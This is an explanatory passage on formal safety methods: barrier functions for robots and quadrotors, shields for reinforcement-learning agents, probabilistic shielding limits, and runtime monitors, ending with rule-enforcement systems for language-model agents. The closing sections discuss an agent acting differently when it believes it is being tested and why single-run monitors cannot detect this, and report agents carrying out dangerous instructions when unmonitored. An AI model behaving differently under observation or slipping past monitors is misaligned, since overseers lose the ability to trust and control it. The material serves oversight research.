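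Many inputs affect the safety requirement only indirectly, as the brakes affect distance by first changing speed. A high-order barrier function handles this by applying the condition more than once. For the car, we start with h = d and define h₁ = ḣ + 0.5h = 0.5d − v. If h₁ stays at or above zero, so does h. We then impose the barrier condition on h₁, whose rate of change does contain the acceleration:

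−u − 0.5v ≥ −0.5(0.5d − v).

The car must also start with h₁ ≥ 0, which at 20 m/s means at least 40 metres from the wall. At exactly 40 metres, the condition requires braking at 10 m/s². Brakes limited to 5 m/s² cannot meet it, even though they can stop the car in 40 metres. With these choices of α, those brakes are guaranteed to meet the condition only at speeds up to 10 m/s. The high-order method makes the input appear in the inequality, but engineers still have to check that the input is strong enough to satisfy it.

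An ordinary filter also uses only the current state, so it can let a robot drive into a situation that needs a violent correction. In *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, Safari and Hoagg (2026) have the controller keep a plan that stays safe and ends in a backup set, which is a set that a known controller can keep the system inside. They proved that their optimisation always has a solution within the input limits if the designer can supply a backup set. In 100 trials of a ground robot among dense obstacles, their method had no safety violations and reached the goal more often than the three methods they compared it with.

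### A quadrotor among obstacles

The problem of indirect inputs is especially severe for a quadrotor. It must tilt to move sideways and apply a torque to tilt, so the torque appears only in the fourth derivative of a function of position. Earlier filters usually approved an acceleration and relied on a separate controller to produce it by tilting the quadrotor. A large acceleration could require a tilt that this controller could not follow.

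In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) applied the barrier condition four times so that their filter could choose the torques directly. For each obstacle, h is the squared distance from its centre minus its squared radius, with the radius enlarged as a safety margin. Thrust appears after only two derivatives of h, so they added thrust and its rate of change to the state and made the second derivative of thrust an input. The filter ran on the quadrotor's own computer 250 times a second.

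Liu and colleagues flew a real quadrotor three times over about 5.5 metres, past nine cylindrical obstacles that stood for trees and barrels. It reached its goal each time without a collision. The lowest values of h in the three flights were 0.00311, 0.02958 and 0.05559 square metres. They take the smallest to mean a distance of about 5.5 centimetres, but by their formula for h, the quadrotor was only a few millimetres outside the enlarged boundary.

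In 300 simulated environments with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles, the quadrotor reached its goal 261 times and never collided. In the other 39 runs, it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there. Such a deadlock satisfies the safety property, which only requires the quadrotor to avoid collisions. Liu and colleagues left the problem to future work.

The safe set is provably invariant for the modelled quadrotor if the filter acts continuously and can always satisfy its constraints. Liu and colleagues did not prove that the available thrust and torque are always enough, but inferred it from the flight trials. They also relied on the trials to judge that the difference between continuous control and 250 updates a second is negligible. The filter was given the obstacles' positions, and a motion-capture system in the room measured the quadrotor's position. The trials did not test outdoor flight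 using the quadrotor's own sensors.

### Disturbances, model errors and delays

Suppose a wind that the filter does not account for pushes the point towards the wall at a speed of 0.2. The filter still allows a speed of 0.5h, so in the worst case ḣ = −0.5h − 0.2. The value of h then approaches −0.4, which is 0.4 beyond the wall. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if a disturbance is small enough, the system stays in a slightly larger set, where h ≥ −ε, and ε grows with the disturbance. In this example the engineer could draw the boundary 0.4 before the wall. Their result requires the barrier condition to hold outside the safe set too, so it does not apply to the car with the stopping-distance function.

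A wrong parameter in the environment model, such as a robot's mass, can also invalidate the guarantee. In *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor and Ames (2019) designed a controller that updates its estimates of unknown parameters while it runs. Adaptive controllers designed for stability can let the state stray widely while the estimates improve, but a safety guarantee has to hold from the start, so Taylor and Ames needed stronger assumptions about how wrong the initial estimates could be. They tested the method in a cruise control simulation.

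Digital controllers also hold each input constant until the next update. If the filter for the point updates every three seconds, it can correctly allow a speed of 1 at x = 8, and the point will be at x = 11 by the next update. With this α, the point stays safe only if updates are at most two seconds apart. Real systems update far more often, but a proof for a digital controller still has to account for the time between updates.

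### Learned barrier functions

Researchers can train a neural network to represent h instead of deriving it by hand. Training penalises the network for giving an unsafe state a positive value, or for breaking the barrier condition at a sampled state. As with learned solutions of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, good results at the sampled states do not show that the conditions hold between them, so a separate proof has to cover every state.

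*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. In each region, the method calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the system's equations of motion. If the bounds show that the condition holds throughout the region, the region needs no further checking. If they show a violation, the network is not a valid barrier function. If they show neither, the method splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

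The method proved six trained networks valid over their whole modelled state spaces. The fastest proof took 1.7 seconds, and the slowest took about 36 minutes and examined three million regions. A network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds. dReal, an established solver, took 635 seconds on the network that this method proved valid in 1.7 seconds, and it ran out of time on the largest network.

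One of the modelled systems is a cart carrying a hinged pole. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track, using a force of at most 10 newtons. The proof covers only cart speeds up to 3 m/s and pole angles up to 30 degrees. Vertovec and colleagues did not test the barrier functions on hardware, so their result is about the equations.

Larger networks remain difficult for some tools to verify. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), a tool called SEEV verified barrier functions for one satellite approaching another. A network with two layers of eight neurons took 50 seconds, and one with four such layers took 253. With eight layers of 16 neurons, the tool had not finished after two hours.

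*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids a separate proof by training the network on whole sets of states instead of single samples, so the barrier certificate is valid as soon as training converges. However, training may not converge, and the simplest network did not converge within 10,000 rounds on one of the test systems. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) learns barrier functions from expert demonstrations and checks them by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate sample to estimate how large the errors are likely to be. This gives a guarantee with a stated probability, which is weaker than a proof that the condition holds in every state.

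## Shields that block a learning system's unsafe actions

A filter built from a control barrier function can correct the commands of any controller, even one that is still learning. A **shield** does the same for systems with finitely many states and actions. Engineers compute the shield from a specification and a model of the environment, and it blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of the specification.

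In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. Over many runs of the task, called episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its total reward.

A negative reward can discourage a bad outcome, but an agent learns from the penalty only by receiving it, so it has to cause the outcome at least once, and usually many times. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out that nobody knows whether an action is safe before the agent tries it, and that even a trained policy may contain unsafe actions.

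A learning system also weighs a penalty against other rewards. If speeding through a junction earns one point and a crash loses 1,000, speeding increases the expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below one in a thousand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated grid where it can slip into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout training.

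### How to compute a shield

In 2015, Bloem and others proposed attaching shields to ordinary systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents with a five-step method.

1. Turn the specification into an automaton, which reads each observation and action as it happens and moves to an error node as soon as they complete a bad prefix. Its nodes record as much of the past as the rules need, such as how long a valve has been open.
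2. Write a coarse environment model as a second automaton. It shows which observations can follow which actions, without any probabilities or rewards. It may include events that never happen in the real environment, but it must not leave out any that could.
3. Combine the two automata into a game between the environment and the system. On each turn, the environment picks an observation and the system answers with an action. The system loses if the game reaches an error node. It wins if the environment does something that the model rules out, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct.
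4. Find the winning region, which contains the states of the game from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. A computer starts with every state that is not an error and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set. Since the game has finitely many states, this always ends.
5. In each state of the winning region, permit exactly the actions that keep the game inside it.

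The fourth step is the finite counterpart of computing a backward reachable tube. In every state of the winning region, the shield permits at least one action. The agent can take any permitted action without ever violating the specification, however badly it has learned the task.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could prevent. This minimum depends on the model, because a coarser model fits more environments and the shield then has to block more actions.

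The work of computing a shield depends only on the specification and the environment model, so the same shield can be used with an agent that is a small table of numbers or a large neural network. Checking the ACAS Xu networks, by contrast, meant reasoning about 300 units in each one.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and the agent cannot control how much. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, so the agent has to learn which levels save energy.

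Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 95 litres. Opening the valve looks harmless, because the level can rise by at most 2 litres in the next second. But the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and if no water flows out, the level could reach 101. The model counts any level above 99 as too high, so the highest level at which the agent may open the valve is

99 − 3 × 2 = 93 litres.

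The search for the winning region finds this limit by working backwards. It first removes the states with a level above 99. It then removes those above 97 in which the valve must stay open for one more second, and those above 95 in which it must stay open for two more. Opening the valve when the level is above 93 could lead to one of these states, so the shield blocks it.

The level must also not fall below 1. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres may flow out, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

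The game has 602 states. One represents all violations of the specification, and another represents all tank behavior that the model rules out. The other 600 each combine a water level with a record of the valve's recent settings. Most states are in the winning region, and computing the shield took less than a second.

### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent proposes and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one. Post-posed shields have the advantage of working with agents that have finished learning and were never designed to have a shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then carries out the first safe one.

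When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designers can penalise the agent for proposing it, so that the agent learns to avoid the action without ever causing the violation. Or they can credit the proposal with the reward that the substitute earned, but then the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because they are rewarded as if they were safe. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay in place after training under either scheme, since even penalties do not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions.

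In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested how agents behave when their shield is removed after training. They trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, some with shields and some without. The shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe without the shield than those of agents that had never had one, even when the shielded agents had received negative rewards for blocked actions. The unshielded agents had learned which actions were dangerous by taking them, which a shield prevents.

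### The first experiments

Besides the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on grid worlds, a simulated car and a video game. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. The researchers measured the total reward in each episode, including penalties for violations. Only agents without shields ever got negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster.

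In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, although a shielded agent and an unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty both did. Shielded agents did not always find the best policy either. In the larger grid, the only agent that found the optimal path could rank three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

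A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. A neural network set the car's heading based on the car's position and current direction. The shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. This was enough because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, so it could turn within a radius of about 23 pixels. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

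In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent controls a submarine that picks up divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The second rule is a safety property only in the formal sense. The shielded agent broke neither rule and performed the same as it did without a shield. The agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would have to rely on sensors.

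These were small tasks, and in both grid worlds the shield's environment model was exact. The experiments therefore show that shields can work well when the model is right, but not how they perform when it is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. If whether an action is safe depends on the state of the environment, they reason, nobody can identify the safe actions without knowing something about it.

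### Shields that change while the system runs

A shield computed in advance has to cover every combination of state and action, so state explosion limits it to small environments. Könighofer and her colleagues' shield for Snake instead calculates between decisions during the game. A service robot could do the same while it crosses a corridor, working out which turns will be safe at the end. This saves a great deal of computation, but the shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the agent can still reach a state in which every action is dangerous, as the car did under the rule that looked one second ahead. The calculation also has no guaranteed time limit, so the agent must be able to wait for it.

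In other cases the specification itself changes. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that sees only a square area around it, so new obstacles come into view as it moves. Preparing a separate shield for every possible view is infeasible, because even the paper's coarsest grid has 400 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

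Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield for each cell. When the robot detects obstacles in several cells, the program finds the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. But an action that two shields both permit may lead to a state where they have no permitted action in common, like the car between two lorries. The program therefore searches backwards again and removes the actions that lead to such states. This is faster than computing a new shield because the prepared shields have already ruled out many actions.

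Preparing the shields took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. In 70 simulated navigation problems for each grid, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one. These updates are still slow for this robot, which moves in steps of a tenth of a second.

The robot also has to avoid obstacles it has not seen yet. The shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, and the robot keeps using its old shield until the new one has a safe action for its current position. Corsi and colleagues proved that this prevents collisions as long as the obstacles stay still, though the robot sometimes got stuck.

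*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system for handling failures of the environment model. The system states its assumptions about the environment explicitly and monitors for events that contradict them. When it detects one, a program repairs the specification and computes a new shield. The system is also meant to preserve liveness, so that a shield whose assumptions have failed does not block everything useful.

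### From "never" to "rarely"

All the guarantees so far rule out violations completely, but in some environments no shield can do this. If a robot on an icy floor has a tiny chance of sliding into a pit wherever it goes, the winning region is empty. Even where complete safety is possible, a shield that blocks every action with any risk may leave the agent with very little to do.

Researchers therefore often replace the requirement that a system "never" enter an unsafe state with a limit on the probability that it does, such as "in at most 1% of episodes". This requires a more detailed model of the environment, a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

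A very small probability can still add up. Suppose each episode has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of getting through a million episodes without one is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. After three million episodes, it is about 95%. The limit on each episode therefore has to depend on how many episodes there will be, and a product with many users may run a million in a day.

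Risks add up within an episode too. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that allows a certain risk at each step, and proves its guarantee by summing these allowances. If the allowance is one in a million per step, for example, the risk over a 1,000-step episode could reach about one in a thousand.

A limit on probability, such as a requirement that crashes happen in at most 1% of episodes, is not a safety property as defined earlier. A single bad prefix is enough to show that a system lacks a safety property, but a single crash does not show that the system exceeds the 1% limit. Whether it does depends on the probabilities of all its executions, and a shield observes only the current one.

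Most early probabilistic shields did not account for this difficulty and evaluated each action separately. They compared an action's risk with that of the safest available action and blocked the action if the difference was too great. In the lava example from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high rewards early in training and few violations. However, such shields do not guarantee any particular limit on risk over the whole episode.

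Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show why with a short example. An agent must take three steps, and the last has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. Its total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19% if it takes one of these optional risks and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if it takes both.

Suppose the limit on total risk is 20%. A shield that allows any action with up to twice the lowest achievable risk will allow each of the optional risks, because either one alone raises the total from 10% to 19%. An agent that takes both then exceeds the limit. To prevent this, the shield's decision at the second step has to depend on whether the agent took a risk at the first, which is impossible if the shield uses only the current state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe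 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps improving its shield with new data, but the actions the shield permits still depend only on the current state.

### Limits on average cost

In much research on safe reinforcement learning, designers instead assign a cost to each undesirable event, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping its average total cost per episode below a threshold. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most constraint-based methods limit cumulative cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses such a limit, states that it does not guarantee a low cost in every run.

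Limiting damage in every episode can have very different results from limiting average damage. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy is to go left exactly five times and then right, so every episode has 5 units of reward and 5 of damage. If damage must not exceed 5 units on average, the agent can go left with probability 5/6 each time. Average reward and damage are still 5 units each, but about a third of episodes have more than 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 has 20 or more.

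*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several formulations in use, including the stricter one, in which the total cost stays below the threshold with probability one. "Satisfies its safety constraint" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

A limit on average cost can also guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation, if the costs are chosen suitably. Suppose each unsafe state costs one unit and the average cost per episode is at most 0.01. Then at most 1% of episodes can contain an unsafe state, because each of those episodes costs at least one unit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves such a result for humanoid and flying robots, but notes that the two limits are not equivalent. If 1% of episodes each spend 50 steps in unsafe states, the probability of a violation is 1% but the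 average cost is 0.5. A method that limits average cost to 0.01 would reject this policy, even though it meets the 1% limit on probability.

### Why a shield cannot both guarantee a limit and allow every safe policy

When an unsafe event must never happen, a shield can guarantee that the agent is safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues proved that when the requirement instead limits the probability of an unsafe event, then for every limit strictly between zero and one, there is an environment in which no shield can do both.

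Their example for a limit of 0.5 begins with a random event that sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a cautious action, which is perfectly safe, or a reckless one, which always leads to a bad state. A policy has to specify what the agent does on each side, so there are four possibilities:

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of a bad state | Within the limit? |
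|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Cautious | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cautious | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent goes left and proposes the reckless action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the left, which is within the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the reckless action on the right, because an agent that is reckless on both sides would otherwise always reach a bad state. The shield then interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the right, which is also within the limit. So any shield either breaks the guarantee or changes a safe policy.

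The shield's correct decision on the left depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the shield cannot observe. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because a reckless action on either side is then unacceptable whatever the agent would have done on the other.

One could avoid the theorem by letting the shield inspect the agent's whole policy and calculate the policy's risk directly. But this would give up one of the main advantages of shields, that they work without any knowledge of the agent. It would also be difficult during training, when the policy keeps changing.

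### Three ways to settle for less

A shield cannot have both guarantees, so its designers have to weaken one. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. The shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the current path, and allows only the safest actions once the next choice would push the total over the limit. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in the example it allows the reckless action on both sides, so an agent can reach a bad state every time.

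A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It allows a risky action only when the agent has already been cautious enough to offset that assumed danger. It always keeps to the limit, but in the example it blocks the reckless action on both sides, even though allowing it on one side would also keep to the limit. In the researchers' tests, it permitted only the same actions as a classical shield with a limit of zero.

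The third approach builds a shield gradually, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It then considers the agent's recorded choices one at a time, together with the events that led up to each. A computer calculates the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If the risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on. Otherwise, the shield keeps blocking it.

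In the example, if the first recorded choice is the reckless action on the left, the shield allows it and then always blocks the reckless action on the right. If the records are in the opposite order, the shield allows the action on the right and always blocks the one on the left. Both shields are safe, and neither can allow any further policy without breaking the limit. The order matters in practice because allowing a useless risk early can use up the allowance for a useful one.

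The designers can build such a shield in advance from a log, or build it while the agent is running. In the second case, they must update it only between episodes. If the shield could change during an episode, it would allow the reckless action on whichever side the agent reached first, and the agent would be certain to reach a bad state.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks. The table shows the results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "fixed-margin" shield allows any action whose risk is within a set amount of the safest action's.

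| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Fixed-margin | Built while running | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5%, 85% |
| Drone delivery, smaller model, 20% | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% | 20%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, larger model, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20%, 74% |

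The fixed-margin shield blocked nothing in two of these tasks and exceeded the risk limit in both. In the corridor it was as strict as the classical shield. It did best in the larger drone task, where it allowed more choices than the gradually built shields and stayed within the limit, though its design did not guarantee that. The gradually built shields stayed within the limit in every task and used most of the risk the limit allowed. But with an agent that chose at random in the smaller drone task, they allowed no more choices than the classical shield.

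It was often important for a shield to remember the past. In the larger drone task, a gradually built shield that looked only at the current state allowed just 16% of choices, the same as the classical shield. Remembering required moderate amounts of data and computation. The shields built from logs used a million recorded steps, though about 40,000 were usually enough to get close to the final result. Even the slowest shield handled around 700 decisions a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

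### When nobody knows the probabilities

Heck and colleagues assume that the designers know the exact probability of every outcome. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a set of possible values for each probability and guarantees safety even for the worst values in these sets. The designers can estimate the sets from samples. The guarantee then holds with high confidence, provided that the samples come from the environment where the agent will work.

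The same paper proves that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This appears to contradict the impossibility theorem, because an environment with exactly known probabilities is a special case of one with sets of possible values. Both results can be true only if the two papers define shields differently. The theorem covers shields that have access only to the agent's choices along the current path. It would not apply if, for example, the agent had to declare before going left or right which side it would be reckless on, since the shield could then enforce that choice.

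*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that doesn't need a complete model of the environment. Earlier shields of this kind checked only one or a few steps ahead. This one learns to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions, such as driving to the next junction, will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that assessed single steps, and the agents performed the task equally well. But because the shield's estimates are learned, they can be wrong in situations the agent has rarely encountered.

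## What a monitor can enforce, and its use on language models

A shield needs a model of the environment, and nobody has a good one for an AI agent that reads email, runs code and deals with customers. A **monitor** needs much less. It watches a single execution and can stop or change it when the next step would break a rule. But it has no information about what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances, which limits the requirements it can enforce.

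### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out this limit for monitors that can only halt the program, a class that includes firewalls and most operating system protection. In one example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file, because a message could leak the file's contents. The monitor is an automaton with two nodes. The first node allows every action, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second, which allows everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton has no arrow to follow, so the monitor halts the program before the message goes out.

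Schneider defines a security policy as any requirement on the full set of a program's executions. A program may stop at any time, so finite executions count as complete runs. A halting monitor can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy meets three conditions.

1. It judges each execution separately. The monitor observes only one execution, so its verdict cannot depend on what happens in others. The policy must therefore be a property.
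2. If it rejects a finite execution, it also rejects every continuation of that execution. Suppose some continuation were acceptable. The monitor still could not let the program proceed in the hope of reaching it, because the program might stop first and leave a violation behind.
3. If it rejects an infinite execution, it rejects some finite beginning of it, because the monitor has to halt the program at a definite step.

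Under these conditions, every violation has a bad prefix, so the policy is a safety property. A halting monitor can enforce nothing else.

Suppose a customer pays a shop's program for a service. Once the program has taken the money, a monitor can prevent it from doing anything except providing that service. The monitor cannot make it provide the service, because halting the program after the payment leaves the customer with nothing.

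A halting monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps, but whoever was waiting for the resource still doesn't get it.

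A monitor can prevent some actions but only observe others, such as the tick of a clock. It can therefore enforce a rule only if no violation begins with an action it cannot prevent.

The monitor must also recognise every relevant action. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the rule about files works only if the definition of "send" covers them all. The monitor must also be isolated from the program, which could otherwise change the monitor's record of what has happened.

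### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

A monitor can reject an action and let the program try another, rather than halt the program. Schneider argues that this does not let monitors enforce any additional policies. Monitors can enforce more policies if they can suppress an action, store it and insert it later.

Suppose a shop's program must follow every payment with an order to deliver the goods. If finite executions count as complete, this is not a safety property, because an execution that ends with a payment breaks the rule but a later delivery order would repair it. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to let the payment through and risk the program stopping before it orders delivery. A monitor that can also hold back actions can enforce the rule by withholding each payment until the program issues the delivery order, then releasing both. If the program stops in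 between, no payment is made.

This works only if the program can continue without the result of the suppressed action. If the shop's program waits for a receipt from the bank before ordering the delivery, and the monitor holds back the payment, neither the payment nor the delivery will ever happen.

### Requirements that compare executions

Changing one execution does not help enforce a requirement that depends on several executions. The standard example is noninterference, which *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) defines as the requirement that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs.

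Suppose a program receives a secret bit and prints a public bit. In one execution, the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. It may have copied the secret, or it may always print 1. To find out, we need a second execution in which the secret is 0. The program leaks the secret if it now prints 0, but not if it prints 1. Each execution on its own could have come from a program that leaks nothing, so neither contains a bad prefix that a monitor could detect.

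In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called such requirements **hyperproperties**. A property is a set of executions, and a hyperproperty is a set of properties. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its executions is a member of the hyperproperty. Noninterference contains every set of executions in which the public outputs are independent of the secrets. A limit on a service's average response time is another hyperproperty, since one slow response does not violate it. Clarkson and Schneider also extended the definitions of safety and liveness to hyperproperties, and proved that each one is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

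Removing executions from a system never makes it violate a safety property, but can make it violate noninterference. Suppose a program prints a random bit that doesn't depend on a secret, so an observer learns nothing about the secret. If a monitor halts the program whenever the bit is about to differ from the secret, every bit the program prints equals the secret and so leaks it. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter safety property instead, such as the rule against sending messages after reading a file. This rule also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

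Some hyperproperties become ordinary safety properties if we run two copies of the system side by side, a method called self-composition. We give both copies the same public inputs but different secrets, and treat the pair as a single system. For a program that makes no random choices, noninterference then becomes the rule that the two copies' public outputs never differ. A violation has a bad prefix, made up of a finite beginning of each copy's execution. We can prove the rule with an inductive invariant or a search of the reachable states, though the search may be much longer, since two copies of a system with a thousand states have up to a million combined states. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extend self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all the security conditions of this kind that they had seen.

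The same distinction applies to possible requirements on an AI agent. "Never delete a file without confirmation" is a safety property, because every violation has a bad prefix that ends with the first unconfirmed deletion. A monitor can enforce it with an automaton much like the one for files and messages, as long as the monitor recognises every way the agent can delete a file, including through a script it has written.

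The requirement that an agent behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested isn't a safety property, because it compares executions. If an agent behaves well throughout a test, an agent that always behaves well could have produced the same record, so a monitor can't tell from the record whether the first agent would have acted differently elsewhere. A monitor that watches one execution at a time therefore can't enforce this requirement, even if it observes everything the agent does.

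This requirement resembles noninterference, with the signs of a test as the secret input and the agent's actions as the public output. The parallel is inferred from the definitions and has not been proved for language models, but it suggests how to look for violations. Evaluators could give two copies of an agent the same task, include signs of a test in only one version, and compare what the copies do.

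The evaluators control the signs but not what the agent concludes from them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the test, and the evaluators would have to compare how often each action occurs over many runs. They could also try only a small fraction of possible tasks. The comparison could therefore provide evidence of a difference, but it could not prove there is none.

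### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as requests to run a program, look up an order or issue a refund. Software outside the model carries out these calls, so a monitor can check each one first. The state consists of the calls so far, their results and anything else the monitor records. The people who write the rules decide which states are bad.

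*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model to reconsider, though this last option relies on the judgement of the model that the rule is supposed to control.

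The three researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. Their rules flagged 333 of these. Another 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules caught about 91% of the programs. However, they flagged only 3 of 25 with a side-channel weakness, which can leak secrets indirectly. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged about one in six harmless, and let those run. They had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so these results do not show how well the rules would handle unanticipated risks.

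Another test used an agent that controls a household robot in simulation. One rule lets it pour liquid only on things listed as allowed to get wet. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category, and with them it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on rules about the order of actions. Its system, Agent-C, has a "Before" rule for actions that require an earlier action and an "After" rule for actions that require a later one. For example, a rule for an online shop requires an agent to identify the user by email before looking up an order, and requires the order to belong to that user. A rule can refer to the shop's database as well as to earlier calls.

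When the model proposes a call, Agent-C translates the rules and the calls so far into a logical formula. An automatic solver determines whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, the proposed call would complete a bad prefix, and Agent-C rejects it. If Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it can have the model regenerate only the faulty part of the call. Otherwise it requests a whole new call.

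Kamath and colleagues prove that if the tool calls so far comply with the rules and Agent-C allows another, the longer sequence also complies. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model works or behaves, so it holds for any model. It assumes that the tools report their state correctly, and the guarantee is only as good as the rules.

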